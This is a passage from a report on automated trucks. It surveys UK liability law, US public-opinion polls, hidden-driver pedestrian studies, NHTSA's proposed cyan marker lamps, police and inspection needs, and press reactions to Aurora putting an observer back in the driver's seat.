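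The immunity covers only criminal offenses and similar penalties. Compensation comes under a 2018 law, which makes the vehicle's insurer directly liable to people who suffer losses when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that these provisions took effect in April 2021 and left the underlying law on fault unchanged. This arrangement is good for victims, who get paid without having to prove whether a person or a computer made the mistake, and it leaves the dispute over fault to companies that can afford it.

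Hardly any of the 2024 Act's scheme for trucks was in operation by late 2026. The part that took effect in May 2026 concerns permits for automated passenger services, according to Digital Policy Alert. The government can't authorize any vehicle under the Act until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. In June 2026 the roads minister, Simon Lightwood, was still asking for comments on a draft (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The consultation ran until September, and the government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). Until the government authorizes a vehicle, nobody in Britain can be a user-in-charge, and a safety driver there has no statutory immunity for what the truck does.

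## What the public, police and other drivers make of a person in the seat

People who see someone at the wheel of a moving truck normally assume that person is driving. This is true of almost every truck on the road, except those with an observer in the driver's seat. Pollsters have asked Americans about driverless trucks and about human operators, but none appears to have asked about trucks in which the person at the wheel takes no part in the driving.

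### What the polls measured

A March 2026 poll comes closest to a comparison. Big Village surveyed 2,023 adults online, and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for stricter vehicle rules, paid for the poll. According to AI Online (2026), 85% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless tractor-trailers and delivery trucks, and 83% were concerned about large tractor-trailers in general. But 54% were "very concerned" about the driverless trucks, compared with 39% for large tractor-trailers in general.

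Most people are already nervous around heavy trucks, and taking away the driver seems to make them more worried without greatly increasing the number of people who worry. The comparison is rough, because only the driverless question included delivery trucks. Opinion also seems stable, since 86% were concerned about driverless trucks in an earlier Advocates poll, reported in ITS Digest's *Americans Concerned About Sharing Roadways with Driverless Cars*.

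The Teamsters released a poll of 600 likely Illinois voters, drawn from an online panel, in which 78% opposed allowing driverless heavy trucks on the state's roads. Almost two-thirds opposed any driverless vehicles, according to *ABATE, Teamsters release polls on driverless taxis* (Miller, 2026). Impact Research conducted the survey in January (Teamsters, 2026). The union wants the legislature to keep these trucks out, so it had a reason to publish a high number, but the finding that more people opposed driverless trucks than driverless vehicles in general fits the Advocates result.

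Poll answers can depend heavily on what respondents are told first. ABATE of Illinois, a motorcyclists' group, paid for a survey of 503 likely voters about driverless taxis. The share with a very unfavorable view rose from 22% to 35% after respondents heard that certain safety rules were not yet in place. Total opposition rose only from 50% to 54%, so the information mostly strengthened the opposition of people who already disliked the idea.

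Two surveys come closer to the question of a person on board. In March 2025 the Teamsters announced that 79% of California voters supported human operators in autonomous vehicles, according to Air Freight News' *Teamsters endorse autonomous vehicle bill AB 33* (2025). Three in four of the 8,567 people surveyed by a research center at the University of Texas at Austin wanted to be able to take manual control of an automated vehicle if something went wrong, according to TBD National Center's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*.

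Both results suggest that people want someone in the cab who can intervene. An observer whose employer has told her not to intervene may not be the "operator" those Californians had in mind, and some of them might feel misled if they knew her instructions.

The other recent surveys concern cars or automated vehicles in general:

- Pew Research Center (2026), a nonprofit that runs its own polls, found in February that 71% of Americans would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car.
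- In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 adult citizens that the polling company published under its own name, 58% said they would feel unsafe driving in a city with driverless cars. Only 21% said so of a city without them.
- About a quarter of the respondents in the Texas center's survey would be comfortable driving alongside an automated vehicle.
- The group Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States polled three Texas cities. Only 25% of those asked in Dallas and 22% in Houston, the two ends of Aurora's first route, considered automated vehicles safe, according to FOX 4's *Poll* (2026).

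None of this shows whether a person in the seat reassures anyone. A pollster could find out fairly cheaply by randomly assigning respondents to three groups. The first would hear about an automated truck with a person supervising it, the second about one with a person at the wheel who has no duty to supervise it, and the third about one with an empty cab. If the first two groups gave the same answers, people would be reacting to the person's presence. If the second group answered more like the third, they would care what the person was there to do.

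### Drivers dressed as car seats

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) wanted to see how people would react to a car with no driver, but California did not yet allow one on public streets. They borrowed an idea from a YouTube prank and dressed a driver as a car seat. The costume was a wire frame stiffened with papier-mâché under an ordinary seat cover, with see-through black fabric around the head. The driver steered by holding the bottom of the wheel.

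The team fitted a Volkswagen e-Golf with a roof-mounted lidar, cameras and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". They drove it through a crosswalk and a traffic circle on the Stanford campus, timing it to reach the crosswalk just as somebody was about to cross. The driver was cautious on the first day. On the second, he approached faster, stopped later, and then briefly moved forward again as the pedestrian was about to step out.

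The study covered 67 people. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver, yet they dealt with the car smoothly except when it moved into the crosswalk in front of them. In an earlier trial, reported in *Ghost driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2015), more than 80% of participants believed the car was driving itself.

Later studies found that a seemingly empty driver's seat does change some behavior. Li, Currano and colleagues (*On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, 2020) drove a car with a hidden driver past 130 pedestrians in the Netherlands. Groups looked at this car for longer than people walking alone did, but at a normal car for less time. In Britain, Large, Hallewell and colleagues (*I, AV*, 2023) saw some pedestrians gesture to a car with no visible driver, apparently to thank it or to show that they meant to cross.

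People don't always notice an empty driver's seat. In earlier hidden-driver studies, they spotted the missing driver in only about 80 to 90% of encounters. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024) therefore included a session in which cyclists called out "Yes, driver" or "No driver" as soon as they could tell.

The novelty may also wear off. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed Americans who had dealt with real automated cars that had no operator on board, and their paper's title, *It's just another car driving*, suggests how unremarkable such a car can seem.

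All of these experiments used cars, mostly at low speed and near pedestrians. A motorist on an interstate has a worse view of the person in a truck's driver's seat. A car doing 70 mph takes about ten seconds to pass a 70-foot truck doing 65, and for most of that time the car's driver is beside the trailer, well below the cab's windows.

### When a person makes the truck look ordinary

An observer in the driver's seat has the opposite effect to the costume, making an automated truck look human-driven. Li and colleagues also showed 101 people online videos of hidden-driver cars. The only significant predictor of whether viewers believed a car was autonomous was whether they had noticed that nobody seemed to be driving. If that holds for trucks, a motorist who sees a person at the wheel will probably take the truck for a conventional one, despite its sensors.

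Researchers who want the public to react to automation therefore try to hide the person in the driver's seat. In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the test car drove itself, and the team hid its backup driver behind the sun visor.

Mistaking an observer for the driver seems mostly harmless on the open highway, where motorists should leave a heavy truck plenty of room whoever is driving it. The risk is greater where people negotiate by eye contact, such as at a truck stop or the gate of a freight depot. Rothenbücher and colleagues cite federal advice that pedestrians should make eye contact with drivers to be sure they have been seen. But a mechanic who catches an observer's eye and then steps in front of the truck still doesn't know whether the software controlling it has detected him.

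An empty seat would then be safer than a person whose face is misleading, because the mechanic would know to look for another sign. But the danger is smaller if people rely mainly on what the vehicle does. According to *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), pedestrians have long used a vehicle's distance, speed and braking to judge when to cross, and field studies with hidden drivers suggest they still do.

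No one appears to have published a comparison of how motorists behave around marked and unmarked automated trucks. Aurora's study on Interstate 45 recorded reactions to a stopped truck's warning lights, so it doesn't show whether people cut in front of a moving truck more often when they know a computer is driving.

### Blue-green lamps

On October 23, 2026, NHTSA proposed letting manufacturers fit automated vehicles with cyan (blue-green) marker lamps that would come on only when nobody in the vehicle is expected to watch the road. The lamps would be four to eight steady lights at least 15 inches above the ground, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026). Potter explains in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that a driverless vehicle without the lamps would still be legal. Garner-Bunch reported that the proposal would cover trucks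 too.

The lamps would depend on what the person in the cab is expected to do, which a motorist can't see through the windshield.

| Arrangement | What a passing motorist sees | Lamps, if fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Person driving by hand | Someone at the wheel | Off |
| Safety driver, system on | Someone at the wheel | Off |
| Observer in the driver's seat, system on | Someone at the wheel | On, if she has no duty to watch the road |
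| Observer in the sleeper berth, system on | An empty seat | On |
| No one on board | An empty seat | On |

A company that lit the lamps with an observer in the seat would be declaring publicly that it did not need her to watch. If it left them off, people could fairly ask why. The lamps would therefore be a useful check on whether a job title matched the job. Kodiak, for example, could presumably not light them while it expected its "safety observer" to take over.

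But motorists could easily misread the lamps. Many will probably assume that cyan means a computer is driving and that no cyan means a person is. The second assumption would be wrong for any automated truck built without the lamps and for every truck with a safety driver, which much of the industry's testing uses in late 2026.

The argument for marking self-driving trucks is that people can adjust to a vehicle if they know what it is. They would stop expecting a wave from the person in the cab, and wouldn't be alarmed to see her hands behind her head. Drivers may also welcome the marking. In a 2021 survey by the motorists' organization AAA and a Harvard project, 53% of US drivers said they would feel less safe near a self-driving semi, but 62% said they would feel safe if such vehicles were clearly marked, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Shows Drivers Fear Sharing the Road with Autonomous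 Vehicles* (2021).

The argument against marking the trucks is that some people would take advantage of them. A motorist who believes the software will always brake might cut in more closely or refuse to let the truck merge. About one in five respondents to the Texas survey said they would step out in front of an automated car more readily than in front of one with a human driver. But these are stated intentions about cars, and many people would presumably be more cautious in front of an 80,000-pound truck at highway speed.

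Still, the worry is worth testing before the lamps become common. A developer could run the same trucks on the same road, covering the lamps on alternate days, and use the trucks' sensors to measure how closely other vehicles cut in. Leaving trucks unmarked may not protect them much, because anybody who wants to bully one can already look for the sensors or the developer's name on the door.

### What police and inspectors need

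An officer who stops a conventional truck needs someone to pull over, identify herself and produce a license and the truck's papers. A roadside inspector also needs the driver to show her medical certificate and record of hours, then work the lights and press the brake pedal while the inspector checks underneath. If the truck is automated, the inspector needs to be certain that the system can't move it before anyone crawls under it.

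A safety driver can do everything a traffic stop requires, but a stop could become awkward with an observer in the seat. The officer sees a woman behind the wheel and asks for her license, and she replies that she wasn't driving. In Texas she may be right, but a drunk driver might say the same, so the officer needs a way to check whether the system was on. The truck's recorder should show this, but the officer probably couldn't read it at the roadside. Calling the company would be quicker, and a lit cyan lamp would at least support her claim.

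The same problem arises if an officer sees her texting at 65 mph. Texting is an offense for a safety driver, but the law is unclear for an observer, and the officer can't tell from a patrol car which one she is.

If the cab is empty, officers have to deal with the company by phone. This is why developers have response plans for Texas, and why California has a 30-second rule for answering emergency calls. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of truck inspectors, has also designed a different inspection for these trucks. Specially trained staff examine the truck before it sets off, and the truck then reports its condition electronically to officers along the route, who can let it pass unless they see a hazard. This moves the human work to the depot and makes officers depend more on inspections by the carrier's own people, so they will want to audit some of those inspections.

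A truck that a company calls driverless may still have someone in it, which creates a different problem for rescuers. Firefighters who see an empty driver's seat and a row of cyan lamps at a crash could conclude that nobody is inside, while one of Aurora's roadside workers lies injured in the sleeper berth. They should search the berth regardless, and the company should be able to tell them immediately how many people are aboard.

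### How people read "driverless"

When Aurora's observer moved to the driver's seat in May 2025, trade reporters treated it as a retreat. TTNews ran the headline *Aurora Reverses Course, Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat*, and Heavy Duty Trucking called the move "a sudden reversal" that put human "drivers" back behind the wheel. Aurora answered that its system was still responsible for all the driving and that its development plans had not changed.

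"Reversal" was fair, because Aurora had promoted its launch on the basis that nobody was behind the wheel, and less than three weeks later somebody was. But "drivers" was wrong by Aurora's description of the job. Axios's headline was the most accurate, using both "driverless trucks" and "a human observer behind the wheel". Most readers would probably find that contradictory, but it fits the way Aurora and SAE International use "driverless".

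These headlines are commentary that shows how editors understood the change. No pollster seems to have measured how the public understood it, so the discussion below is about what people could reasonably have inferred.

Motorists could infer that the person in the cab was able to grab the wheel, but not that she was watching the road. A motorist who felt safer because she was there was relying on a safeguard Aurora had not promised.

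A person in the seat was only weak evidence that truckers' jobs would survive automation, though truckers might see it as a good sign. The observer was there at a manufacturer's request, and Aurora left her out once it had other trucks. Truckers also have practical doubts that having someone in the seat doesn't settle. Overdrive's *Driverless-truck tech* describes a reader survey in which 56% were most concerned about a disaster caused by a crash or remote tampering. One respondent asked whether an automated truck would check that a flatbed load was still secure. A trained observer could do that at a stop, but so could a worker riding in the back.

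Freight customers could conclude that their loads would travel much as before, with someone on hand after a breakdown. They could also conclude that there was little reason to expect cheaper freight soon, because Aurora was not yet saving the cost of a person. Customers were cautious anyway. Tech.co's *65% of Freight Pros Expect Self-Driving Trucks on US Roads by 2050* reports that 19% of 518 freight professionals surveyed in May 2025 would choose a self-driving truck over recruiting a new driver.

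Investors had the most to learn from the move, which was poor evidence that the software had got worse but much better evidence that Aurora needed its suppliers' agreement. Aurora planned eventually to stop owning the trucks and have customers buy them from manufacturers such as PACCAR and Volvo, so a manufacturer that wanted a person in the seat could delay the business even if the software was ready. Aurora's shares fell by nearly 25% in five trading sessions around the time of the move, but a co-founder had just left for General Motors and the short seller had published its report, so the fall doesn't measure how investors reacted to the observer.

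Aurora could have avoided much of the confusion by announcing, in one sentence, who was in the cab and whether that person had to watch the road. People can't reliably infer either fact from the word "driverless".
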